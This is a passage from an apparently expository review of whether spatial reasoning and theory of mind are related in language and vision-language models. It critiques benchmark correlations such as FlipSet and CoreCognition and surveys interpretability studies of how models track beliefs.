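Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two scores of model i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a spatial test and 50, 40, 70 and 80 on a test about beliefs. Then r is 1,200 / √(2,000 × 1,000), or 0.85.

Now suppose the belief test is so easy that only the weakest of the four models makes any mistakes, and the scores are 100, 95, 100 and 100. The correlation falls to 0.26, although the models are the same. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. A test that nearly every model fails causes the same problem, called a floor effect.

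Chance also matters when there are few models. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation across n models is

```
tanh( atanh r ± 1.96 / √(n − 3) )
```

### Three questions about one card

FlipSet, the test in which most answers repeated the camera's view, is the most direct attempt to separate spatial skill from theory of mind in vision-language models. Each picture shows a card printed with a string such as 81 and a toy monkey on the far side of the card. The model has to say what the monkey sees. For the card printed with 81, the options are 18 (the correct answer), 81 (the camera's view), 78 (similar in shape) and 87 (unrelated).

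Wang and colleagues used 28 strings, from single letters to mixtures such as W819, and put the options in 12 orders, which gave 336 questions per model. The 103 models had from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters. The newer families, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, date from early 2025.

On average, the models answered 9.0% of the questions correctly. The median was 5.4% and the best score was 33.9%. About 76% of all answers gave the camera's view, 8.3% gave the similar string, 5.3% gave the unrelated one, and the rest were invalid.

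Nine out of ten of the models tested scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so accuracy is a poor way to rank them. The Falcon and OmniLMM models each got 25.0% correct and chose the camera's view 50.0% of the time, exactly as they would have by always answering "A". The correct option appears equally often in each position, but the camera's view is option A in six of the 12 orders and never option D. A preference for "A" therefore looks like egocentric bias, though it can't explain why models chose the camera's view 76% of the time on average.

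Wang and colleagues then asked 24 of the models two more questions about the same pictures:

| Question | Label | Average score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the monkey see a different string from the one in the picture? | Theory of mind | 90.4% | 50% |
| What would the string be if it were rotated by 180°? | Mental rotation | 26.1% | 25% |
| What does the monkey see on the card? | Level 2 perspective taking | 10.3% | 25% |

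These are the correlations between the three scores, with intervals from the formula above:

| Pair of scores | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation and Level 2 | 0.746 | 0.49 to 0.88 |
| Theory of mind and Level 2 | 0.010 | −0.40 to 0.41 |
| Theory of mind and mental rotation | −0.116 | −0.50 to 0.30 |

The way the test works makes two conclusions unsafe. The first, from Wang and colleagues, is that models know that others see things differently and have some ability to rotate strings, but cannot combine the two. The second, which the correlations seem to support, is that Level 2 perspective taking in models depends on spatial skill and has nothing to do with theory of mind.

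### A theory-of-mind question with one right answer

Wang and colleagues chose strings that look different after a rotation, so the right answer to the theory-of-mind question is always "yes". A model that answers "yes" every time scores 100%. Góral and colleagues avoided this problem in their LEGO test by making half of the correct answers "yes" and half "no".

Thirteen of the 24 models scored 100% on this question, and nine more scored between 83% and 99.7%. Only two scored much lower, Janus-1.3B at 24% and Gemma-3-12B at 15%, so they usually said "no". The other models' scores barely vary, so the correlation with Level 2 perspective taking depends heavily on these two. Removing them changes it from 0.01 to −0.24, and also removing InternVL2.5-38B changes it to 0.06.

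The interval from −0.40 to 0.41 is compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction. An accurate interval would probably be wider, because the formula assumes the models are independent, but the 24 models come from five families and eight are versions of LLaVA-OneVision.

The question also requires very little theory of mind. It doesn't involve a belief, a desire or an intention, and answering it doesn't require working out what the monkey sees. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they use "theory of mind" as a simplified label. A near-zero correlation with this score is therefore very weak evidence about whether spatial skill correlates with the ability to attribute beliefs.

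### An upright card with a rotated answer

A second problem is that the answer FlipSet counts as correct doesn't match what the monkey would see. Wang and colleagues describe a white card standing upright on a wooden floor, with the camera in front of it and the monkey facing its back. If the card is opaque, the monkey sees a blank sheet, and none of the four options is right. If the print shows through, the monkey sees a mirror image. FlipSet's answer is the string turned upside down in the plane of the card. Someone would see that if the card lay flat on the floor and they stood on the opposite side, as in the Rotating Figure Task.

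| Card shows | Upright card, seen through from behind | FlipSet's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| d | b | p |
| q | p | b |
| nod | bon, with the n reversed | pou |
| 81 | 18, with the 1 reversed | 18 |

The two views are nearly the same for a string like 81, but they differ for most of the strings. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat reasoned that a "q" looks like a "p" from the opposite side. That is correct for a see-through upright card, but it was scored as a confusion between similar shapes.

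This mismatch limits what the low accuracy can show, because a model that represented the described scene perfectly would still be marked wrong on most cards. But few models seem to have done so, since average accuracy would rise only to about 17% even if every answer in the "similar string" category were a correct mirror image. The preference for the camera's view is a more robust finding, because the camera's string is also wrong for a see-through card. With an opaque card, though, a model might reasonably pick the string on the card as the least bad of four wrong options. FlipSet alone therefore leaves some doubt about how egocentric these models are.

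The mismatch matters even more for the correlation of 0.746. For every card, the mental-rotation and Level 2 questions have the same picture, options and correct answer. A model could do equally well on both by ignoring the monkey and rotating the string, while one that tends to repeat whatever string it reads will do badly on both. Many models seem to have repeated the string, since 13 of the 24 scored below 25% on mental rotation. Scores on two such similar questions would be expected to correlate highly, so the correlation doesn't show that taking a viewpoint depends on mental rotation.

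### Why multiplying the scores misleads

The claim that models can't combine their skills rests on comparing their Level 2 scores with a prediction. If Level 2 requires both theory of mind and mental rotation, and a model succeeds at each independently, its Level 2 score should be the product of its scores on those two skills. For example, a model with 100% on theory of mind and 40% on mental rotation should get 40% on Level 2. Of the 24 models, 22 scored below their predicted value, typically by about half.

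Guessing can produce a shortfall of this size. Suppose a model can really rotate 20% of the strings, and guesses among four options on the other 80%. Its mental-rotation score is

```
0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40
```

Suppose that on the monkey question the model rotates the same 20% correctly, but gives the camera's view whenever it can't work out the answer. It then scores 20%, half of the predicted 40%. The score is lower because the model has replaced random guesses with an answer that is always wrong, not because it has failed to combine its skills.

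The prediction was probably too low for the two exceptions, Janus-1.3B and Gemma-3-12B, because both models usually said "no" to the theory-of-mind question. Gemma's scores of 15% and 41% give a prediction of 6%, and it got 11%. The test's logic would instead imply that the two models that understood least about the monkey's view were the only ones that used their understanding fully, which is less likely.

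Wang and colleagues also report that 16 models scored above chance on mental rotation but at or below chance on Level 2, but the individual scores they publish show this pattern in nine. A better test of combination would use a card that lies flat, offer the mirror image as a separate option, and compare each model's two answers for the same card. If a model rotates "nod" correctly when asked to, but says that someone opposite sees "nod", it has failed to apply its rotation skill to the other person's view.

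### Good at intentions, bad at viewpoints

A test of intentions comes closer to what psychologists mean by theory of mind. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 37 models on two sets of questions. IntentBench has 100 pictures, mostly of ambiguous everyday scenes, and tests whether a model can tell what someone is trying to do. PerspectBench has 241 questions based on Jean Piaget's three-mountain task, in which a child chooses the picture that shows what someone else sees. PerspectBench replaces the mountains with three or four drinks cans, and a doll looks at them from different sides.

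Every model beat chance (25%) on intentions, but none beat chance (29%) on viewpoints. GPT-4o came close to the human score on IntentBench but did worse than most other models on PerspectBench. Across the 37 models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.025, with an interval of −0.30 to 0.35, so a strong relationship between these particular scores is unlikely.

Gao and colleagues relate this to the two accounts of mind-reading. Judging intentions may only require general knowledge about how people behave, as the theory-based account holds, while Level 2 perspective taking requires simulating another's position. Models would then be able to judge intentions but not simulate another's position. This explanation fits the result, but there are simpler ones.

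The intention questions can be easy for reasons unrelated to minds. A related question from the same group asks whether a person is trying to swim at home or clean the fish tank. A model could answer correctly just by knowing that people clean fish tanks and don't swim in them, without representing this person's goals. Gao and colleagues raise a similar concern that everyday scenes may be more common in training data than scenes of dolls looking at cans.

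The viewpoint scores also don't measure amounts of ability. Gao and colleagues point out that the models scored below chance, which suggests that they systematically gave the egocentric answer rather than failed to see the picture. If so, a model that reads the scene more accurately will give the egocentric answer more reliably and score lower. Larger models did have slightly lower viewpoint scores, although their intention scores were higher. The correlation between viewpoint scores and another score can be near zero even if the underlying abilities are related, because a better model may lose as many points through its bias as it gains through its skill.

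### Twelve abilities in 230 models

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, extended the comparison to 12 abilities. Their CoreCognition benchmark has 1,503 questions, and they gave it to 230 models with 11 different prompts. Three of the abilities matter most here:

- Spatiality is a basic grasp of positions and distances.
- Perspective is seeing what others see.
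- Intentionality is seeing what others want.

CoreCognition isn't independent of the two previous tests. IntentBench and PerspectBench grew out of it, and several of the same researchers worked on CoreCognition, IntentBench, PerspectBench and FlipSet.

Li and colleagues arranged the abilities in the order children acquire them, with spatiality first, perspective later and intentionality last. If early abilities support later ones, models that do well on spatiality should also do well on the others. Correlations were above 0.65 within some groups of abilities, mostly the advanced ones, but many other correlations were below 0.4. Spatiality correlated weakly with most later abilities, as did perspective with abilities from other stages.

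For specific values, the scores of 16 models that Li and colleagues listed on a conference poster give a rough idea:

| Pair of abilities | r across 16 models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spatiality and perspective | 0.32 | −0.21 to 0.70 |
| Spatiality and intentionality | 0.26 | −0.27 to 0.67 |
| Perspective and intentionality | 0.27 | −0.26 to 0.68 |

All three correlations are weakly positive and about equal, so perspective correlates no more strongly with spatiality than with intentionality. But 16 selected models are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0 from one of 0.6.

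The perspective scores also depend on the version of the results. GPT-4o scored 11% on the poster and 43% in the paper. The paper gives partial credit when a model chooses the right answer in only some orders of the options. The poster may have required the right answer in every order, which would explain why its scores are generally lower. More seriously, seven rows of the paper's table have perspective scores between 55% and 83% but intentionality scores of only 24% to 35%. Six of these rows are for reasoning models, out of eight in the table, and one is for an ordinary version of InternVL3. Every other model listed scored much higher on intentionality than on perspective. The paper reports that reasoning models did worse on perspective than their ordinary counterparts, which is hard to reconcile with those seven rows. A correlation calculated from this table would mostly reflect them.

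Performance on 10 of the 12 abilities predicted how well models did on 26 public benchmarks, and perspective was one of the two exceptions. Since the perspective score hardly correlates with anything else either, its weak correlation with intentionality is not specific to theory of mind. Perspective taking may be a separate ability in models, or the score may mostly reflect how strongly each model is biased toward the egocentric answer.

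### Spatial tests that barely agree with each other

Comparing a model's spatial ability with its theory of mind assumes that the model has a general level of spatial skill. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Evaluating Visual Language Models' Basic Spatial Abilities*, examined this assumption using nine tests that psychologists use on people. They grouped the tests under five abilities: spatial perception, spatial relations, orientation, mental rotation and visualisation. In a visualisation test, the model has to identify the shape that appears when a plane cuts through a solid. In the orientation test, it has to label each turn on a street map as left or right.

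The 13 models, all from 2024, averaged 25 points out of 100, compared with 68 for people. The correlation between any two of the five abilities was below 0.4. Xu and colleagues conclude that the abilities are independent.

That claim is too strong, because with 13 models even an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.78. The overall scores were also low and close together, ranging from 16 to 31, and on tests with two to five options guessing could account for much of that range. Three models scored zero on the orientation test, where Xu and colleagues gave no credit to models that repeated one answer throughout. A zero given for repeating an answer reflects a failure to follow the task as much as a poor sense of direction.

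Still, the result is a reason for caution about studies that use only one spatial test. Tests based on mental rotation of a printed string, the cans in PerspectBench and the rooms in Theory of Space may rank the same models differently. If so, "better at space" has no single meaning, and researchers have to say which spatial ability they expect to go with theory of mind. A test of inferred directions in a layout is more relevant to spatial maps than a test of folding cubes.

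Random error in the scores also weakens correlations. The reliability of a test is the correlation that its scores would have with those from an equivalent second version. If the errors on two tests are unrelated, then

```
observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)
```

If the true correlation between spatial skill and theory of mind across models is 0.6, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the expected correlation between the scores is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.33. Researchers who find a weak correlation between the scores therefore need to report the reliability of both tests, so that readers can tell a weak relationship from a noisy measurement.

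### Removing general ability

The opposite error is to take a strong correlation as evidence of a specific link, when some models may simply be better at almost everything. A partial correlation estimates what remains of the relationship between space (s) and mind (m) among models with the same general ability (g):

```
r(s, m | g) = [ r(s, m) − r(s, g) · r(m, g) ] / √( (1 − r(s, g)²)(1 − r(m, g)²) )
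```

For example, suppose spatial scores and theory-of-mind scores correlate at 0.6, which looks like a substantial link. If general ability correlates at 0.8 with the spatial scores and at 0.7 with the theory-of-mind scores, the partial correlation is

```
(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √(0.36 × 0.51) = 0.04 / 0.43 ≈ 0.09
```

General ability accounts for nearly all of the apparent link.

Something similar seems to happen in FlipSet. Wang and colleagues do not report partial correlations, but the names of their 24 models include their sizes, a crude measure of general ability. The logarithm of size correlates at 0.83 with mental rotation and 0.74 with Level 2 perspective taking. Holding size constant lowers the correlation between mental rotation and Level 2 from 0.746 to about 0.35, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.67. The remaining correlation could easily come from the options and correct answers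 that the two questions share.

A hidden general factor can also lower a correlation. In the study by Gao and colleagues, larger models tended to score higher on intention (a correlation of about 0.53) but slightly lower on viewpoint (about −0.13). Holding size constant raises the correlation between the two scores from 0.025 to 0.11, which is still close to zero. The adjustment is only approximate because the sizes of closed models such as GPT-4o are not public.

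CoreCognition gives another hint of a general factor. Correlations between abilities were slightly higher across all 120 models that could take every question than among the best of those models. Li and colleagues attribute this to floor effects, because the weakest models fail at everything. A wide range of general ability would have the same effect, and a study could find a correlation between spatial and theory-of-mind scores just because it included some very weak models.

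Size is a poor stand-in for general ability, since a new small model can outperform an old large one. A score on tasks that involve neither space nor minds, such as arithmetic or grammar, would be better. If the general score included spatial puzzles, controlling for it would also remove some of the spatial skill under study. Even with a good measure, the partial correlation would hide a real link between space and mind if models used one mechanism to keep track of places, beliefs and the steps of a calculation. The mechanism would count as general ability, so the adjustment would remove its effect.

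### What a test of mental states should require

The result also depends on which test is used to measure theory of mind. In FlipSet, the model must judge whether two views differ, and in IntentBench, it must infer what someone is trying to do. Neither test requires the model to track a false belief.

In the usual Sally false-belief story, the right answer is always the place where Sally left the marble, so a model that has seen many such stories could give that answer without considering what Sally knows. Li and colleagues used a method that would expose this shortcut, though they applied it to their own questions. They changed the picture in each of 45 CoreCognition questions so that the opposite answer became correct. In one pair, the model has to say whether a drawing looks like a duck or a rabbit after a quarter turn, and the GPT model in their example said "rabbit" both times. Almost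 none of the models tested did equally well on the original and altered questions. Some of the largest, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but scored below chance on the altered ones.

For the Sally story, the altered version could say that Sally watched through a window as Anne moved the marble, so she should now look in the box. A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly, so one that always answers "where Sally left it" scores 0% instead of 50%. Other versions could make the box transparent or have someone tell Sally about the move. A model's reliability across such versions is more informative than its score on the familiar story. If some models have learned the standard answer and others work out what Sally knows, they get equal scores on the familiar story, and correlating those scores with spatial skill would miss the difference that researchers want to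 study.

Asking models to act on a belief is a stricter test than asking about it. Several models in the Director Task could list the blocks the director saw but then moved the wrong one. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports a similar gap in 16 vision-language models that had to coordinate with each other, with 200 trials per model. The prompts told models how many levels of belief to reason about, such as what a partner believes, or what the partner believes about them. These instructions did not reliably change the models' behaviour to match the specified level. Most models failed to produce non-verbal signals that pointed consistently in one direction, and when there were signals, the partners failed to interpret and act on them.

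A model could therefore do well on a verbal test of theory of mind and badly on a coordination test. Correlating coordination scores with spatial skill is also questionable, because a signal that has to point somewhere is partly spatial. A model with a poor sense of direction would do badly even if it understood its partner's beliefs. Researchers would then find a correlation between spatial and theory-of-mind scores that they had built into the test, as happened with the two rotation questions in FlipSet.

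The text version of the Sally story avoids this, because the model doesn't have to work out any lines of sight. FlipSet, PerspectBench and CoreCognition don't compare false-belief scores with the quality of a model's map, but a study could do so with existing methods. For each model, researchers would need three scores:

- the accuracy of its written map of rooms described in text, as in Theory of Space;
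- the share of paired false-belief stories in which it answers both versions correctly;
- its accuracy on questions about neither space nor people.

The main result would be the partial correlation between the first two scores, with the third held constant. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the study would need about 30 models if the true correlation is 0.5 and about 86 if it is 0.3. The models would have to be reasonably independent, so 12 versions of one model would count as far fewer than 12 models. With 24 models, FlipSet could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.54, even if its theory-of-mind question had been good.

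## Looking for machinery shared by tracking places and tracking beliefs

Scores on spatial and theory-of-mind tests can't show whether the two abilities share a mechanism inside a model. General ability can raise both scores together, and the scores can be unrelated even when the abilities share a mechanism. For example, a model might use the same mechanism to look up where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is, but lose most of its points on the spatial test by misreading pictures.

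Causal interventions can test for shared parts within a single model. Researchers find the components that one ability depends on, disable them, and measure the other ability. Suppose disabling 1% of a model's units lowers its accuracy from 80% to 50% on layout questions and from 80% to 55% on false-belief stories. As a control, researchers can disable a random 1% instead. If that does as much harm, the model is sensitive to damage in general. They can also test the model on arithmetic with the original units disabled. If accuracy there also falls by 25 points, those units probably do something that most tasks need.

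Swapping activity between prompts, as in Qin and colleagues' mosaics, is more informative than disabling parts of the model, because the hypothesis predicts a particular answer after a swap.

### How a model looks up what someone believes

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of belief tracking. It uses short stories in which two characters each fill an opaque container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. If neither can see what the other does, the right answer to what Bob believes about the cup is "unknown".

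The main experiments each used 80 examples that Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered correctly. The researchers propose that the model gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID, a code for whether it came first or second in the text. Bob, the bottle and beer are "first", and Carla, the cup and coffee are "second". The model then answers a question about Carla and the cup in three steps.

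1. While reading the story, it copies the ordering IDs of the character and the container to the vector at the drink. The vector at "coffee" now records "second character, second container, second drink".
2. At the end of the question, the last token's vector contains "second character, second container". Attention matches this to the vector at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
3. The last token uses "second drink" to find the same vector again, and this time brings back the word "coffee".

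Prakash and colleagues call steps 2 and 3 lookbacks. In a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two places. The later copy works as a pointer and the earlier one as an address, and attention retrieves whatever is stored beside the address. This suits a model that processes a story before the question appears.

To test the account, the researchers copied vectors into this story from a second story that mentioned Carla and her cup first. In some experiments, the second story also had new drinks, with tea in Carla's cup. The question was always what Carla believes the cup contains.

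| Vectors replaced | Layers where it worked | Answer changed from "coffee" to |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers, with the drinks' vectors held fixed | 20–34 | beer |
| Drinks (same words, opposite order) | 33–38 | beer |
| Last token | 34–52 | beer |
| Last token | after 56 | tea |

The third row is the most informative because "beer" is the wrong answer in both stories, so the edit can't have copied it from the second one. The model should give this answer if the last token's vector contained only "first drink", which means tea in the second story and beer in the original. After layer 56, the vector contained the word itself, and the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 cases. Cui and colleagues found a similar sequence in images, where a vision-language model identified "the third square" before it retrieved a colour.

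### When one character can see another

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer about what Bob believes is in the cup becomes "coffee". Prakash and colleagues copied vectors from a story with this sentence into one that said Bob could not see her, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

Replacing the vectors of the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, while replacing the vectors of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Neither edit worked alone between layers 24 and 31, but making both together worked at every layer from about 10 onwards. A lookback would explain the gap, because the sentence would hold an address and the later tokens a pointer to it, and changing only one would leave the two mismatched. The model seems to use this visibility lookback to add what Carla knows to what Bob knows.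 With only two characters, the experiment doesn't show exactly what the lookback retrieves, though the results fit Carla's ordering ID.

This visibility step resembles perspective taking, except that the text states who can see whom, so the model never has to work out a line of sight. An ordering ID gives an item's order in the story, not its place in a room. The stories are also simpler than Sally's, because nobody changes a container that someone else has filled, so no belief goes out of date.

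The three steps aren't specific to beliefs, either. A model could use the same lookups to work out which drink Carla poured. Qin and colleagues found similar lookups with family stories, where models attached names to roles and looked them up when asked.

### A shared slot for belief and reality

Sally's story requires two values for the marble's location, the real one and the one Sally believes. Two papers from July 2026 examine how models keep such values apart. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used prompts in which Anna believes a red cup is blue.

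They searched for a small set of directions in the activations, called a subspace, that controls the answer. For each candidate subspace, they replaced only the part of an activation that lies within it:

```
h′ = h + R Rᵀ (h_donor − h)
```

Here h is the original activation, h_donor is the activation from another prompt, and the columns of R are the subspace's directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If h is (5, 2), h_donor is (1, 7) and the subspace contains only the first number, h′ is (1, 2). An optimiser adjusts R so that the swap changes the answer as often as possible, while the model stays fixed.

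This method found a value slot at the token for the colour. A subspace trained to control answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real colour, with 87–95% of its original effect in models from three families, compared with about 3% for a random subspace. Damage to this slot would therefore impair answers about the world roughly as much as answers about beliefs. A linear probe on the same token still classified the colour as a belief or a fact without error, so the token carried this distinction even though the slot didn't depend on it.

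The model chose between belief and reality at the end of the question, in what Steele and colleagues call a router. They copied the router's activity from a prompt about someone's belief that another object was, for example, green into a prompt where the model would normally have given the cup's real colour, red. The model then answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never "green". This worked in 100% of cases, as did the opposite switch from belief to reality.

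The routers for belief and reality were almost separate. Using one in place of the other produced at most 28% of the normal effect. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router lowered accuracy on beliefs from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router lowered accuracy on reality from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions changed almost nothing.

Some beliefs weren't stated and had to be inferred from which of two painters an observer saw. Changing whom the observer saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases. These inferred beliefs mostly occupied the same slot as stated ones. Steele and colleagues suggest that the lookbacks found by Prakash and colleagues compute the inferred belief and write it to that slot.

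### Which "spaces" share a router

In the companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked whether other contexts use the same arrangement. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier used the term "mental space" for any context in which a thing's properties can differ from its real ones, such as a painting that shows a red cup as blue.

They tested nine kinds of context: paintings, beliefs, dreams, films, the past, yesterday, hypotheticals, possibilities and reported speech. None was a physical location, so no prompt gave a cup one colour in the kitchen and another in the garden. The values were mostly colours, though some checks used other properties such as height and material. The belief paper did use stories about moved objects, but only to measure accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 57–65% on these stories, compared with 88% on another kind of false-belief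 question, because it often chose a location by its position in the text.

Probes could read the alternative colour in all nine contexts, and the main swapping experiments covered five broad types: belief, past time, possibility, hypotheticals and paintings. The researchers trained a router on one type, applied it to the others, and computed a transfer index:

```
transfer = (effect on other type − effect of random subspace) / (effect on own type − effect of random subspace)
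```

If a random subspace changes 35% of answers, and a trained one changes 100% for its own type and 83% for another, the index is (0.83 − 0.35) / (1.00 − 0.35), or 0.74. The index averaged 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. Steele and colleagues had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism. A router trained on the past also controlled statements about the future. Routers trained on paintings transferred less well than the others, and belief was no more separate from hypotheticals than from other types.

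The prompts limit what this can show, because each gave just two colours, one for reality and one for the alternative. A subspace that encoded only "choose the colour that isn't the real one" would transfer between all five types, even if the model used something else to tell a belief from a painting. A better test would put a belief, a painting and reality in one prompt. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the model has separate routers for two such alternatives.

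They did find separate routers in some nested contexts. In prompts where Alice used to believe one thing and now believes another, the routers for her past and present beliefs had no effect on each other, although both used the same value slot. The slot is therefore a better candidate for general machinery than the routers. If it also holds places, interfering with it would affect both spatial and belief answers, even if the two had no special connection.

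### A model for the spatial experiment

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, investigated whether theory of mind shares machinery with pragmatic reasoning, such as recognising irony or an indirect request. Their design combines scores with interventions. If the two abilities share machinery, they predicted three patterns in the scores of 48 models:

- Models that score higher on theory of mind should score higher on pragmatics. They did, with a correlation of 0.68.
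- Given a model's size, family and training, it shouldn't help to know which ability a task tests. The estimated difference was close to zero.
- Theory-of-mind scores should predict pragmatics scores better than general language scores do. They did.

All three results can also be explained without shared machinery. The second prediction would hold for two unrelated abilities if their tests were equally hard, and the uncertainty around the estimate was larger than the effect of model size. For the third, the general language scores came from tests of grammar and of inference between sentences. Theory-of-mind and pragmatics tasks both require following a story, so a general ability to follow stories could produce the same advantage.

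The researchers therefore looked inside 20 of the models. They adapted the method neuroscientists use to locate brain regions, which compares activity on two kinds of story. In one, someone's keys are moved while he is out, and in the control, a printed bus timetable is out of date. Both involve outdated information, but only the keys story involves a mind. Three other sets of stories covered irony and deceit, economic games, and moral intentions.

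For each unit, a t-test compared its activity on the two kinds of story at the last token before the answer. The researchers set the units with the largest differences to zero, up to 1% of the model, and measured accuracy again. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of units that showed the least difference. These are the estimated drops across all models and sets of stories, on a log-odds scale where 0.25 would take a score of 70% down to about 64.5%:

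| Comparison | Drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind, compared with the intact model | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Theory of mind, compared with removing control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Pragmatics, compared with the intact model | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Pragmatics, compared with removing control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| General language, compared with the intact model | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
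| Pragmatics, compared with general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

Tsvilodub and colleagues call this suggestive evidence for shared machinery. The effect specific to the selected units is small, since removing control units caused about three quarters as much damage as removing the selected ones. The last row also doesn't show whether performance fell more on pragmatics than on general language.

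An additional test on 13 models is more relevant to places. The models read what each of several boxes contained and had to complete a statement about one of them. Removing the theory-of-mind units harmed this task more than theory of mind or pragmatics for most ways of selecting those units. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent. Units that researchers selected for beliefs therefore also matter for remembering what is in each box. But a box is only a label here, because the text doesn't say where any box is.

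A spatial version of the experiment would replace pragmatics with questions about layouts. The stories used to select units could contrast a room description that requires the model to combine directions with an equally long one that only requires recall. Researchers should also test the model on beliefs with the "spatial" units removed, and on layouts with the "belief" units removed.

### Why the choice of control matters

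Two other studies show how such an experiment could go wrong. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on 11 language models and five vision-language models. Removing the units they had selected for theory of mind did no more harm than removing random units. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units they had selected by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic did more harm.

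Their theory-of-mind units came from only ten stories of each kind, while Tsvilodub and colleagues used 100 per condition, so the selection may have been poor. But if arithmetic units can impair theory of mind, a similar result for spatial units would show little on its own. The spatial experiment needs both random units and arithmetic units as controls.

The control stories can also hide a shared mechanism. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026) found attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that track the difference between an earlier representation and the current state of the world. These heads contributed to the model's answers whether the earlier representation was a person's belief or a photograph. Sahin concludes that the model may solve false-belief tasks with a general mechanism for detecting when a representation is out of date. If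 so, comparing false beliefs with outdated photographs or timetables would cancel out much of the mechanism researchers want to find.

### Position in a text is not position in space

One result appears to connect theory of mind with position more directly. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* that changing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters (80,000 in a model with 8 billion) could lower its theory-of-mind scores.

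To choose the parameters, they used the average squared gradient to estimate how sensitive the model's errors on theory-of-mind questions were to each one. They excluded those that were also important for predicting ordinary text and set the remaining sensitive ones to the average of the other parameters in the same matrix. Perplexity, in the table below, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

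| Model | Theory-of-mind score: before / after | Perplexity: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7% / 49.0% | 6.14 / 7.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% / 43.4% | 6.85 / 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3% / 38.1% | 7.46 / 8.20 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8% / 63.4% | 7.77 / 7.67 |

The researchers tried several proportions of parameters and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind scores most, which exaggerates the typical effect. Random changes didn't produce a similar drop. The damage wasn't specific to false beliefs. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on one false-belief question hardly changed, from 68.5% to 67%, but accuracy when the character knew the truth fell from 94.5% to 69%. Most of the models also got worse at copying text and at a general knowledge test.

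The connection with position comes from rotary position encoding, which most of these models use. Before attention compares a query with a key, the model rotates pairs of numbers in both by angles that depend on where their tokens are in the text. For a query at token i and a key at token j, the match is

```
match(i, j) = Σₘ qₘᵀ M(j − i, m) kₘ
```

where M(j − i, m) rotates the m-th pair by an angle proportional to the distance between the tokens. Wu and colleagues found that the sensitive parameters mostly affected the pairs with the strongest activity under this encoding. Changing them disturbed how the model distributed its attention, especially to the first token of the text. Jamba doesn't use rotary encoding, and its scores did not fall. But Jamba also differs from the others in its basic design, so the encoding may not be the only reason.

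The positions in this formula are places in a sequence of words. Suppose a description of the small room puts the desk by the east wall. Changing "east" to "west" moves the desk four metres but may leave every token's position unchanged. Adding a sentence about the weather at the start shifts every later token without moving anything in the room. Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work, described the result in terms of how models represent word positions. Attention depends on those positions as much to follow a recipe as to connect a character with what the character saw. The study therefore gives no evidence of a link between spatial maps and theory of mind.

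Images could be different, because an image's position codes do refer to places in the picture, and vision-language models use them in part to build their codes for objects' positions. Changing those object-position codes and then testing how well the model tracks beliefs would be more relevant, but Wu and colleagues studied only text.

### A specific link or general binding

If tracking places and tracking beliefs do share parts, there are two possible explanations. The link could be specific, with the model using its machinery for representing layouts and viewpoints to track beliefs as well. Or the model could have general machinery for binding any item to any role and finding it again. It would then use the same machinery for a desk by a wall, a daughter in a family, a drink in Carla's cup and Sally's belief about the marble.

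The experiments so far fit general binding better. Removing "theory-of-mind" units harms memory for the contents of boxes, the same attention heads handle beliefs and photographs, and belief and reality share a value slot. But none of these experiments required the model to combine directions or change viewpoint, so they could not have detected a specific link. They also used short, artificial prompts. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) points out that finding such machinery in transformers doesn't establish that they use it for ordinary language comprehension.

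The order in which models learn the tasks doesn't show whether they share machinery either. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested models at many points in training. The models generally learned to say where an object was, and who had moved it, before they could predict where someone with a false belief would look. Belief tracking might build on location tracking, but the location questions might also just be easier.

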